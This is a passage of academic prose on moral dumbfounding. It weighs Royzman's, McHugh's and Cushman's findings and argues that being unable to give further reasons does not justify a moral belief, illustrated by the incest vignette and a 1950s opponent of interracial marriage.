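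This reply is right that having no further reason is not a fault in itself. It also helps settle a dispute over people who say "It's just wrong" or "Because it's incest". Royzman and colleagues count these answers as reasons because they appeal to a norm. McHugh and colleagues object that stating the content of an intuition is not giving a reason for it. Each side is right about a different question, since the norm against incest is a reason for condemning Julie and Mark but not a reason for accepting the norm. Cushman and colleagues make a similar distinction. Most of their participants could state the principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but might well have been dumbfounded if asked *why* it is worse.

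But getting stuck is weak evidence that one has reached a first principle. People also get stuck because a reason has not occurred to them, or because an interviewer has talked them out of mentioning it. Haidt's students began by citing inbreeding and emotional damage, which would be odd if they thought incest wrong whatever its effects. They may have felt obliged to give a reason, but people who explicitly call an act wrong in itself also appeal to its effects. In Royzman's third study, some students chose the view that breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong even if nobody is harmed. When the researchers asked them for a further reason, about 71 per cent appealed to bad consequences in general. These students misdescribed what their belief rested on, because either the principle was not basic for them or they made up a reason for it when asked.

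The reply would also protect unjustified beliefs. A white American in the 1950s might have condemned marriage between black and white people, lost every argument about it, and gone on saying that it was just wrong. If running out of reasons justified a belief, his would be justified too. Yet his belief probably depended on false ideas about black people, which he could have corrected by getting to know some of them.
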